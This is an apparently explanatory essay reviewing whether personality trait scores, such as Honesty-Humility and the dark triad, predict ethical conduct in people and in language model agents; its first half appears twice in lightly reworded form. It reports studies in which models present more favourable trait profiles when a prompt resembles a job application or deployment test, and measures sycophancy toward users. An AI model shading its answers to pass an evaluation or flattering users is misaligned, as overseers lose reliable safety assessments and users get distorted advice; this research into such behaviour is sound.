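# Do personality trait profiles predict ethical behaviour in language model agents?

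## Traits linked to ethics in people, and what prediction means for a model

Psychologists use personality traits to describe how people differ in what they habitually feel, think and do. Researchers have recently applied the same measures to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and part of this work concerns ethics. Some people lie, cheat and exploit others more readily than most, and a few traits are associated with this behaviour. If something similar held for language models, a short questionnaire or a measurement of a model's internal state might show which models are likely to deceive or do harm before anyone deploys them. This matters most for agents, which are language models that take a series of actions towards a goal, such as in a game, in a simulated workplace or with software tools.

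Research on people provides a standard of comparison because psychologists have often measured traits and conduct separately, with real money at stake. Even in those studies, the link between traits and conduct is weaker than the everyday idea of "character" suggests.

### The traits and their questionnaires

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that recurs across situations and differs between individuals. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) treats traits as probabilistic descriptions of fairly stable patterns in how someone responds to a class of situations. On this view, an honest person may still lie sometimes, but does so less often than other people when there is something to gain by lying.

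The best-known model of personality is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A typical agreeableness item has respondents rate how much they sympathise with other people's feelings. The HEXACO model has six factors: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. Honesty-Humility is the factor that sets it apart from the Big Five. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) describes four facets of Honesty-Humility: sincerity is being genuine in dealings with others, fairness is avoiding fraud and corruption, greed avoidance is a lack of interest in luxury goods and signs of status, and modesty is being unassuming. For one fairness item, respondents rate how strongly they agree that they would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught.

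The dark triad consists of Machiavellianism (cynical, calculated manipulation), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness with poor self-control), all at levels found in the general population, not only in clinics. Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams coined the term in 2002 for people who tend to be "callous, selfish, and malevolent in their interpersonal dealings", a phrase quoted in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012).

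Researchers often measure the triad with the Short Dark Triad (SD3), which Jones and Paulhus published in 2014 after four studies with 1,063 participants. The last study compared people's scores with ratings by others who knew them. The SD3 has 27 statements, nine for each trait. "People see me as a natural leader" counts towards narcissism, "I'll say anything to get what I want" counts towards psychopathy, and one Machiavellianism item is about using clever manipulation to get one's way. Respondents rate each statement on a Likert scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

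Five of the 27 statements describe the opposite of the trait, according to Millisecond's *Short Dark Triad Personality Test (SD3)*, so the scorer first subtracts those answers from 6. Each trait's score is then the mean of its nine answers, as in PsyToolkit's *Short Dark Triad*. Suppose someone answers 2 to seven ordinary psychopathy items, and 4 and 5 to two reversed ones, such as a statement about avoiding dangerous situations. The reversed answers become 2 and 1, the nine values add up to 17, and the psychopathy score is 17/9, or about 1.9. Because so few statements are reversed, a respondent who strongly agreed with everything would average about 4.3 over the 27 items, even without having any dark trait.

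In *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), Muris, Merckelbach and colleagues found that the three dark traits were substantially intercorrelated and questioned whether they are distinct enough to treat separately. To explain this overlap, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that all dark traits come from one underlying disposition, the dark factor or D. D is a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or even enjoying the harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The idea is modelled on the general factor of intelligence, which psychologists posit to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In one D item, respondents rate whether they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to suffer with them.

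Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, used data from more than 165,000 respondents to build a 70-item questionnaire for D, with half of the items reversed to offset people's tendency to agree with statements. D accounted for about 85% of the variation the items shared. Features specific to one trait can still matter. In an experiment they cite, all three dark triad traits were associated with cheating when the risk of getting caught was low, but only psychopathy was when punishment was likely.

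### Correlation, variance explained and Cohen's d

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is the mean of the products of each person's two scores, where each score is expressed as the number of standard deviations (the typical spread around the average) it lies above or below the average. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.

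Squaring a correlation (r) gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in one measure that go along with differences in the other. A correlation of .20 explains 4% of the variance. The other 96% comes from the situation, other traits, measurement error and luck.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5, about 69% of the higher group score above the average of the lower group.

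Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, can mislead when the subject is a language model. People who receive the same instruction still differ a good deal from one another, but repeated runs of one model under one prompt may barely differ, so even a small difference in means can produce a large d. If two prompts produce average scores of 2.0 and 2.2 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each, then d is 4. A value that large is almost unheard of in psychology, yet few readers would notice the difference in the model's conduct.

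### How well the traits predict conduct in people

Much of the evidence on cheating comes from tasks in which participants roll a die or toss a coin in private and earn a few euros if they report the winning result. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers know how often honest people would win. If c is the share of people prepared to lie and p is the chance of an honest win, the share who claim a win is c + (1 − c) × p. For example, if p is 25% and 45% of participants claim a win, c is 0.20/0.75, or about 27%.

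Heck and colleagues pooled the raw data of 16 such studies, with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. They estimated that 26% of people overall were prepared to lie. The figure was 38.1% among people one standard deviation below the mean on Honesty-Humility and 14.8% among people one standard deviation above it. Each further standard deviation of Honesty-Humility roughly halved the odds of cheating (odds ratio 0.53). That is a medium to large effect by psychology's conventions, and it barely changed when they controlled for age and sex.

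Honesty-Humility was the only HEXACO factor with a noteworthy link to cheating. Big Five Agreeableness was also linked to cheating (odds ratio 0.75), but it added nothing to the prediction once Honesty-Humility was accounted for.

Two worries about this result carry over directly to language models. The first is that people might cheat, or refrain from cheating, just to stay consistent with the questionnaire answers they had just given. Half of the studies therefore left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, and in some cases about half a year, and the link was no weaker in those studies. The second worry is circularity, since some fairness items are more or less questions about dishonesty. When Heck and colleagues tested each facet separately, modesty and greed avoidance predicted cheating about as well as fairness did, and all four facets had odds ratios between 0.63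 and 0.67. Each facet rests on only two or three items, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it makes it unlikely that a few questions about dishonesty produce the whole effect.

An effect of this size still predicts any one person's behaviour poorly. Roughly 62% of people one standard deviation below the mean would not cheat. The estimated probability of dishonesty was below one half for 92% of the participants, so the best guess for each of them would be "honest".

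The links between personality traits and ethical behaviour are smaller outside cheating tasks. Thielmann and colleagues combined 770 studies of economic games, in which players divide money or decide whether to cooperate. Across six games, Honesty-Humility correlated .20 with prosocial choices, which benefit others, often at a cost to oneself. Machiavellianism and psychopathy each correlated −.16 with these choices, and narcissism −.11. The correlation for Conscientiousness was practically zero.

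| Trait | Behaviour | r | Variance explained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | Prosocial choices, six games | .20 | 4% | Thielmann and colleagues |
| Honesty-Humility | Giving in the Dictator Game | .26 | 7% | Thielmann and colleagues |
| Machiavellianism | Prosocial choices, six games | −.16 | 3% | Thielmann and colleagues |
| Psychopathy | Prosocial choices, six games | −.16 | 3% | Thielmann and colleagues |
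| Narcissism | Prosocial choices, six games | −.11 | 1% | Thielmann and colleagues |
| Dark factor | Cheating to avoid a dull task | .34 | 12% | Moshagen and colleagues |
| Dark factor | Generous division of money | −.43 | 18% | Moshagen and colleagues |
| Dark factor | Paying to reduce another's payoff | .22 | 5% | Moshagen and colleagues |

The correlations behind these averages also vary considerably between situations. In the Dictator Game, one player splits a sum and the other has no say, so the first player is free to be greedy. The correlation with Honesty-Humility there was .26. It was .02 for the responder in the Ultimatum Game, who can only accept or reject someone else's offer. Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait affects behaviour only in situations that allow people to express it, which for these traits means situations where they can exploit someone. People's choices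 are themselves only moderately consistent across games, with a correlation of around .40 between one game and another.

Whether the money was real made little difference for most traits, but all three dark triad traits had stronger links to selfish play when the payoffs were imaginary. This complicates research on language models, because a model can't spend what it wins, so the payoffs in every game it plays are arguably imaginary.

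The table's figures for the dark factor are higher, but they come from two samples of roughly 500 people each, which the scale's developers collected. I trust the meta-analytic figures more as a guide to typical size.

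## Traits linked to ethics in people, and what prediction means for a model

Psychologists use personality traits to describe how people differ in what they habitually feel, think and do. In recent years researchers have applied the same measures to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some of this work concerns ethics. In people, a few traits are linked to lying, cheating and exploiting others. If something similar were true of language models, a short questionnaire or a measurement of a model's internal state might identify models that are likely to deceive or do harm before anyone deploys them. This matters most for agents, which are language models that take a series of actions towards a goal, whether in a game, in a simulated workplace or with software tools.

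Research on people provides a benchmark for language models because psychologists have often measured traits and conduct separately, with real money at stake. Even in people, the link between the two is weaker than the everyday idea of "character" suggests.

### The traits and their questionnaires

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that recurs across situations and differs between individuals. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) uses a definition of traits as probabilistic descriptions of fairly stable patterns in how someone responds to a class of situations. On this view, an honest person lies less often than other people when lying would benefit them, but may still lie sometimes.

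The best-known personality model is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For a typical agreeableness item, respondents rate how much they sympathise with other people's feelings. The HEXACO model has six factors: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) describes four facets of Honesty-Humility, the model's distinctive factor: sincerity (being genuine in dealings with others), fairness (avoiding fraud and corruption), greed avoidance (being uninterested in luxury goods and signs of status) and modesty (being unassuming). For one fairness item, respondents rate how willing they would be to steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught.

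The dark triad consists of Machiavellianism (cynical, calculated manipulation), narcissism (an inflated sense of importance and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness with poor self-control), all at non-clinical levels. Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams coined the term in 2002. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) quotes a description of the people it refers to, who tend to be "callous, selfish, and malevolent in their interpersonal dealings".

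Researchers often measure the triad with the Short Dark Triad, or SD3, which Jones and Paulhus published in 2014 after four studies with 1,063 participants. The last study compared people's scores with ratings by informants. The SD3 has 27 statements, nine for each trait. "People see me as a natural leader" counts towards narcissism, and "I'll say anything to get what I want" counts towards psychopathy. One Machiavellianism item is about using clever manipulation to get one's way. Respondents rate each statement on a Likert scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

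Five of the 27 statements describe the opposite of the trait, according to Millisecond's *Short Dark Triad Personality Test (SD3)*, so the scorer first reverses those answers by subtracting them from 6. The score for each trait is then the mean of its nine answers, as in PsyToolkit's *Short Dark Triad*. For example, if someone answers 2 to the seven ordinary psychopathy statements, and 4 and 5 to the two reversed ones, such as a statement about avoiding dangerous situations, the reversed answers become 2 and 1. The nine values add up to 17, so the psychopathy score is 17/9, or about 1.9. Because so few statements are reversed, a habit of agreeing inflates the scores. A respondent who strongly agreed with everything would average about 4.3 over the 27 statements.

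In *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, Muris, Merckelbach and colleagues (2017) found that the three dark traits correlate substantially with one another, and questioned whether they are distinct enough to treat as three traits. To explain the overlap, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that all dark traits grow out of one underlying disposition, the dark factor or D. They defined D as a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or maliciously causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. D is modelled on the general factor of intelligence, which psychologists posit to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For one D item, respondents rate whether they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant suffering with them.

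Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, built a 70-item questionnaire for D using samples totalling more than 165,000 people. They reversed half of the items to offset people's tendency to agree with statements. D accounted for about 85% of the variation the items shared, but the parts specific to a single trait can still matter. They cite an experiment in which all three triad traits were associated with cheating when the risk of getting caught was low, but only psychopathy was when punishment was likely.

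### Correlation, variance explained and Cohen's d

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To compute it, researchers convert each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average), multiply each person's two converted scores, and average the products. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.

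Squaring a correlation (r) gives the variance explained, the share of the differences in one measure that goes along with differences in the other. A correlation of .20 explains 4% of the variance. The other 96% comes from the situation, other traits, measurement error and luck.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.5, about 69% of the higher-scoring group score above the average of the lower-scoring group.

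Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within each group, can mislead when the subject is a language model. People given the same instruction still vary considerably, but repeated runs of one model under one prompt may barely differ, and this small variation inflates d. If two prompts produce average scores of 2.0 and 2.2 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each, d is 4, which would be extraordinary in psychology, even though the averages differ by only a fifth of a point.

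### How well the traits predict conduct in people

Much of the evidence on cheating comes from a task in which participants roll a die or toss a coin in private and report whether they got the winning result. Reporting a win usually pays a few euros. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers know how often honest people would win. If c is the share of people prepared to lie and p is the chance of an honest win, the share who claim a win is c + (1 − c) × p. For example, if p is 25% and 45% of participants claim a win, c is 0.20/0.75, or about 27%.

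Heck and colleagues pooled the raw data of 16 such studies, with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. They estimated that 26% of people overall were prepared to lie, compared with 38.1% of those one standard deviation below the mean on Honesty-Humility and 14.8% of those one standard deviation above it. Each additional standard deviation of Honesty-Humility roughly halves the odds of cheating (an odds ratio of 0.53). That is a medium to large effect by psychology's conventions, and it barely changed when they controlled for age and sex. No other HEXACO factor had a noteworthy link to cheating. Agreeableness in the Big Five did (an odds ratio of 0.75), but it added no predictive power once Honesty-Humility was included.

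Two worries about this result also apply directly to language models. The first is that people might cheat, or refrain from cheating, to stay consistent with the questionnaire answers they had just given. Half of the studies therefore left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, and the link was no weaker in those studies. The second is circularity, since some fairness items are more or less questions about dishonesty. When Heck and colleagues analysed each facet separately, modesty and greed avoidance predicted cheating about as well as fairness did, and the odds ratios for all four facets were between 0.63 and 0.67. Each facet was measured with only two or three items, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it makes it unlikely that a few questions about dishonesty produce the whole effect.

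An effect of this size is still a poor guide to any one person. Even at one standard deviation below the mean, roughly 62% of people would not cheat. The estimated probability of dishonesty was below one half for 92% of the participants, so the best guess for almost every individual would be "honest".

In economic games, where players divide money or decide whether to cooperate, the links look weaker. Thielmann and colleagues combined 770 studies of six such games to examine prosocial choices, which benefit others, often at the player's own expense. Conscientiousness had practically no link to these choices, and even morally relevant traits explained only a few per cent of the variance. The table compares their figures with those Moshagen and colleagues obtained for the dark factor.

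| Trait | Behaviour | r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | Prosocial choices, six games | .20 | 4% |
| Honesty-Humility | Giving in the Dictator Game | .26 | 7% |
| Machiavellianism | Prosocial choices, six games | −.16 | 3% |
| Psychopathy | Prosocial choices, six games | −.16 | 3% |
| Narcissism | Prosocial choices, six games | −.11 | 1% |
| Dark factor | Cheating to avoid a dull task | .34 | 12% |
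| Dark factor | Generous division of money | −.43 | 18% |
| Dark factor | Giving up money to reduce another's payoff | .22 | 5% |

The dark factor is a stronger predictor, but its figures come from only two samples of roughly 500 people each. The scale's developers collected both samples, so the meta-analytic figures are the safer guide to typical effect size.

The correlations behind these averages also vary considerably between situations. Honesty-Humility predicted behaviour best in the Dictator Game, where one player splits a sum and the other has no say, so the first player is free to be greedy. Its correlation with the behaviour of responders in the Ultimatum Game, who can only accept or reject an offer, was .02. Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait affects behaviour only where the situation allows people to express it, and for these traits that means a chance to exploit someone.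 People's choices in one game also correlate only moderately, at around .40, with their choices in another.

For most traits, the link to behaviour in the games was about as strong with real money as with imaginary money. But all three dark triad traits were more strongly linked to selfish play when the payoffs were imaginary. This complicates research on language models, because a model cannot spend what it wins, so its payoffs are arguably always imaginary.

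Questionnaires predict other questionnaires far better than they predict behaviour. In the data of Moshagen and colleagues, D correlated .92 with a scale for seeing the world as a ruthless competitive jungle, and .65 with self-reported aggression. But people's reports of their own past crimes correlated only .09 with whether they cheated in the task, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. A study that measures "behaviour" with a second questionnaire will therefore tend to find a strong correlation whether or not the first questionnaire predicts what people do.

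Later work has mostly narrowed the list of useful traits. Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, gave 1,916 people two paid opportunities to cheat, about five weeks apart. The dark traits were associated with dishonesty, almost entirely through the dark factor they share. Self-control was not linked to cheating, and neither were scores on the "lie scales" that psychologists add to questionnaires to catch respondents who flatter themselves. O'Boyle and colleagues found that the dark triad explained a moderate share of the variance in counterproductive workplace behaviour, such as theft and abusive supervision, but not in job performance.

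### How a language model comes to have a trait profile

A trait profile is a set of scores on several traits. The most direct way to get one for a language model is to give it a personality questionnaire, item by item, and score the answers as one would a person's. The resulting self-report scores describe what the model writes about itself. They make up its default profile when nobody has assigned it a character to play.

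Researchers can also induce a trait in a model. They can write a prompt that assigns it a persona, which is a character to speak and act as. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples to change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Or they can use activation steering, which changes the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes to produce each word, without changing its weights. Because researchers set an induced trait rather than discover it, the trait is an experimental treatment, like a dose of a drug.

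The last way to measure a trait is to infer it from what the model does or computes. A personality classifier is a trained model that assigns traits to text or actions. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, and activations further along it give a higher trait score. Inferring traits this way can also be circular. If a classifier labels an act of deception "Machiavellian", that label cannot count as a prediction of the deception.

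### Three claims about prediction

Three claims are easy to confuse but need different evidence. The first is that models with darker trait scores behave worse than other models. The second is that a single model behaves worse when someone gives it a darker character. The third is that a model's current trait scores predict whether it will misbehave later.

The claim about differences between models is the closest to what personality psychologists study, with models in place of people. Testing it requires many models, a questionnaire score for each, and a behaviour measure, which is a separate score for what each model chooses or does in a task. Getting enough models is difficult because detecting a correlation of .20 with reasonable confidence takes nearly 200 independent cases, and language models are seldom independent. Many share training data, developers or a parent model. With twenty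 models, a study can detect only a very strong relation.

The persona claim is much easier to test than the other two claims because it needs just one model and two prompts. It can also be true when they are false. Suppose ten models all score 1.5 on Machiavellianism by default and cheat in 5% of games. When a researcher tells each of them to be a ruthless manipulator, they all score 4.5 and cheat in 60% of games. The persona has a large effect. But the models do not differ from one another, so their scores cannot explain which of them behaves worse, and the default score of 1.5 did not predict the increase in cheating.

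Pooling equal numbers of games from each prompt makes the problem worse, because Machiavellianism score and cheating then correlate at about .59. That is well above anything in the table of human results, even though the score does not predict cheating at all within each condition. The instruction produced both the questionnaire answers and the cheating, so saying that the trait "predicted" the behaviour only restates the instruction. A better test would describe the trait without mentioning the conduct at issue and then check whether the conduct follows anyway, much as modesty items correlate with cheating in people although they do not mention it.

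Forecasting requires predictive validity, which is how well a test score predicts behaviour measured separately and, in this case, later. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* suggests that a person's D score could help assess how likely they are to reoffend. But Muris and colleagues point out that most dark triad research consists of self-reports collected at a single time, and they recommend studies that follow people over time.

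People's trait scores are stable enough to make prediction feasible. When Moshagen and colleagues gave 77 people the D questionnaire twice, about five weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlated .95. A language model's weights do not change between conversations, but a single sentence in a prompt can change the character it plays, and retraining can change the weights. A forecast for a model therefore has to hold across changes of prompt and training that have no real counterpart in a person's life over five weeks. But it can work even if the human trait labels are wrong. A rise in some internal measurement that reliably came before misconduct would be a useful warning even if the model's questionnaire answers meant nothing and the measurement could not rank one model against another.

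## Questionnaire scores of unmodified models and what the models then do

In an early HEXACO study of a language model, *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the 100-item questionnaire. Its mean Honesty-Humility scores were 4.30 to 4.69 out of 5, whereas people typically average 3 to 3.5. Its scores on the other five factors were within the normal human range. Li and colleagues (2024) gave the Short Dark Triad (SD3) questionnaire to several models, including GPT-4, and the models scored above the human average. People who score high on Honesty-Humility tend to score low on the dark triad, so we would not expect the same model to score above average on both.

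Part of the puzzle comes from how little data there is. Barua and colleagues ran the questionnaire at three temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is) and allowed up to 50 attempts at each. Some of GPT-4's responses were refusals on the grounds that it was only a machine. One attempt succeeded at the lowest temperature, five at the middle one and two at the highest, so the score of 4.69 comes from a single completed questionnaire.

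The same team also gave GPT-4 a different dark triad questionnaire, the 12-item Dirty Dozen, which people answer on a scale from 1 to 9. GPT-4 averaged 1.65 to 2.00 on Machiavellianism, compared with a human norm of 3.78, and 2.83 to 3.85 on narcissism, compared with 4.88. Its psychopathy scores were close to the human norm of 2.47. GPT-4's answers are therefore consistent within this study, and the disagreement is between two questionnaires for the same three traits.

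GPT-4 may have scored low on the Dirty Dozen but not on the SD3 because some items make the respectable answer more obvious than others. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and harmless, and a model trained that way will probably reject a Dirty Dozen item such as "I tend to manipulate others to get my way". The SD3 mixes blunt items with mild ones, such as the statement about being a natural leader, which a model can endorse without admitting to anything bad. A single tendency to give the approved answer could therefore produce high Honesty-Humility, a low Dirty Dozen score and a middling or raised SD3 score. This is a conjecture, and differences in prompts or in the version of GPT-4 may matter as well. A habit of agreeing with statements is a less likely explanation, because it would have raised the Dirty Dozen score too. Barua and colleagues were also suspicious of the Honesty-Humility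 score. They saw no reason why learning to predict ordinary human text should make a model more humble than the people who wrote it, and suggested that the developers' later adjustments might be responsible.

### Answers that change with the reason for asking

If models give the answer that the situation favours, changing the situation should change the score. Psychologists test this in people by asking them to "fake good", as a job applicant might, or to "fake bad", as a defendant hoping for treatment instead of prison might. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, September 2026) applied this method to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

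They used TRAIT, a benchmark that turns questionnaire items into short everyday scenarios, with about 1,000 for each dark trait. Each scenario has four possible responses, two typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low on it. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks a high-trait response. In the baseline condition, the prompt told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other prompts described a reason for the assessment without telling the model how to answer:

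| | Job | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Fake good | Applying to work at a psychological treatment centre | Review of readiness for release |
| Fake bad | Applying to lead a restructuring that will hurt employees | Assessment that could lead to treatment instead of harsh custody |

At baseline, Machiavellianism had the highest median score, and psychopathy scores were near zero for most models. When the job was at a treatment centre, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores fell in most models, and psychopathy scores fell in all seven. The restructuring job raised Machiavellianism and narcissism scores in most models. The court settings had smaller and less consistent effects, and psychopathy scores even rose in two models that were supposed to present themselves favourably.

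Popa and colleagues then told the models to fake bad. In the job setting, most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points. This rise is less informative than it seems because the prompt's instruction to "project a ruthless strategic profile" is close to a definition of Machiavellianism. The court version called for severe psychological impairment instead, so its smaller effect on dark traits is unsurprising. In some of these conditions, GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to between 37% and 61% of the items, probably because of its safety mechanisms.

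The study's index of direction, Q, can be close to its maximum even when few of a model's answers change. It compares the number of scenarios in which a model switched from a low-trait to a high-trait response (n₀₁) with the number in which it switched the other way (n₁₀). The formula is Q = (OR − 1)/(OR + 1), where OR = (n₀₁ + 0.5)/(n₁₀ + 0.5), and Q runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a model with almost no psychopathic responses switches to a high-trait response in nine scenarios out of 1,000 and never switches the other way. OR is then 9.5/0.5, or 19, and Q is 0.9, although the score has risen by less than one percentage point. The percentage-point changes are a better guide to how much a model's answers changed.

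Popa and colleagues did not measure behaviour separately, and they used only one wording for each setting. Even so, their results undermine the idea that a model has a default profile, because the baseline prompt is also a setting, and a slightly different baseline prompt would have given a different profile. This is a problem for safety testing in particular, because a test that decides whether a company may deploy a model resembles a job application, the setting in which the models' answers improved most reliably.

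### The Personality Illusion

A questionnaire that is easy to distort could still predict behaviour, but testing this requires measuring behaviour separately. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt. It used the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. Neither questionnaire measures Honesty-Humility or the dark triad, so the traits closest to ethics are Agreeableness and self-regulation.

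To find where default profiles come from, the study first compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training to follow requests and behave acceptably. The instruction-tuned versions rated themselves about half a standard deviation more agreeable and a full standard deviation less neurotic. Their answers also varied less from run to run on every trait except Agreeableness. Their traits were related much as they are in people, with more agreeable and conscientious profiles also showing more self-regulation, so the questionnaires alone suggest coherent personalities.

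Han and colleagues then gave 12 instruction-tuned models a set of behavioural tasks. The models ranged from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One task, a card game, measured risk-taking, and three were closer to ethics:

- **Social bias.** The model matched names typical of two social groups, such as Black and white Americans, with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty.** The model answered factual questions, half of them involving invented entities, and rated its confidence. It then reviewed each answer and rated its confidence again. One score compared its confidence with its accuracy, and another compared the two confidence ratings.
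- **Sycophancy.** The model answered a moral dilemma with no agreed right answer, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The score recorded whether it switched to the user's side.

The honesty task measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model could still lie to a customer, so the task has little in common with the cheating games used on people.

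Each model answered three times under each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and three temperatures, for 27 runs. For each model and task, Han and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted behaviour from the six trait scores. They then checked whether each coefficient had the sign expected from research on people, which would happen half the time by chance.

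About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the expected direction. Agreeableness matched the expected direction most often, at 62%, but this was still statistically indistinguishable from chance. The expected direction is also not always the ethical one. Agreeable people tend to go along with others, so higher Agreeableness was expected to come with more sycophancy.

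Of the links, 24% were significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected if traits and behaviour were unrelated. Traits and behaviour apparently did move together, but in no consistent direction. This may be because changing the system prompt or temperature affects both the questionnaire answers and the task, for reasons unrelated to what the trait means. The 27 runs of each model may also be so alike that the regressions overstate how much evidence they contain.

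The largest models seemed to do somewhat better. The expected sign appeared 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, the only model whose result was clearly above chance. Each percentage is based on at most 30 signs, because there were six traits and five behaviour scores.

Han and colleagues also gave the models an agreeable persona, written in three ways. Self-reported Agreeableness rose sharply under all three, but sycophancy barely changed under most of them. Researchers have also found this split between self-reports and behaviour when steering a model's activations. The persona result is little help in judging whether default scores predict behaviour.

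One objection to this study is that the tasks may not measure the traits at all. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by first testing their tasks on people. They kept only the 11 tasks in which people's decisions correlated with their own Big Five answers. Two of these tasks measured compassion and trust, ethics-linked facets of Agreeableness, and they had the weakest correlations of the 11, at .28 and .21.

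Yang and colleagues measured the gap between self-report and decision in 14 models by squaring the difference between the two scores for each Big Five trait and averaging the results. People had a gap of 0.445, which corresponds to about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale. Among the larger Qwen3 models, the gap grew from 0.234 with 8 billion parameters to 1.541 (about 1.2 points) with 235 billion. The smallest Qwen3 model had a gap of only 0.189, but only because it answered everything near the middle of the scale.

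A questionnaire can still predict how models differ from one another when there is a gap of this kind. If every model described itself as one point more compassionate than its decisions were, the questionnaire would still put the models in the right order. But the gap does show that nobody should take a model's score at face value. Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap in 12 of 13 models by having each model describe its traits and plan how to act consistently before it decided. This amounts to telling the model to match its self-description, and it raises the question of what happens when a model can see its own questionnaire answers.

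### When self-reports did predict

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, June 2026) partly answers the result of *The Personality Illusion*. The same seven researchers wrote it with one new colleague, and it argues that the earlier test was too hard. Even in people, broad traits predict specific acts weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. The earlier study had also collected the questionnaire answers and the behaviour in separate conversations, linked only by the same settings.

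Their new design varied three things, each with two options. The first was the questionnaire, which was either the Big Five or one based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour. This theory from social psychology holds that people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. Planned Behaviour questions name the act and the situation, such as whether respondents intend to turn over cards carefully in this card game, whereas a Big Five question might be about whether they are cautious in general. In people, stated intentions correlate about .47 with behaviour.

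The second was whether the model did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire, with its answers still in view, or in a new one. The third was the source of variation. The researchers either changed only the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt, or gave the model 30 different personas.

The researchers tested 11 models on the same four kinds of behaviour as before. For the main results, they calculated correlations within each model across 54 conditions, then averaged them over the models. The conditions were 27 combinations of settings, each with two versions of the questionnaire that described opposite policies. A positive correlation therefore means that a model tended to behave accordingly when it stated a stronger intention. The table gives these averages for the three behaviours closest to ethics, with "TPB" standing for the Theory of Planned Behaviour.

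| Behaviour | TPB, same session | TPB, separate sessions | TPB, separate sessions, personas | Big Five, either session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (calibrated confidence) | .67 | .53 | .38 | .07 at most |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 | .07 at most |
| Implicit social bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 | .07 at most |

Big Five scores failed to predict behaviour even under favourable conditions. Of the 88 same-session correlations between a Big Five trait and a behaviour, three were statistically significant, fewer than chance would usually produce, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected. On this point the reply strengthens the original finding.

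The Planned Behaviour results are harder to interpret. For sycophancy, a respectable correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour disappeared when the task moved to a new conversation. The models' answers were fairly stable between the two settings, with a correlation of .59, but their behaviour was not, at −.02. In Qwen3 235B, sycophantic behaviour with the questionnaire in view correlated −.96 with the same behaviour without it. So the questionnaire was changing what the models did. Kocielnik and colleagues describe this as priming, in which a model tends to adopt a policy it has just rated. If so, the self-report works like a mild instruction, and the correlation shows only that the model followed it.

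Honesty held up better, and .53 in separate conversations is the strongest result in favour of self-reports in this literature. The researchers call it provisional because they set up the honesty questions in a way that ruled out one of their checks. It again concerns confidence ratings, so it doesn't show whether a model that says it is honest will avoid deceiving someone.

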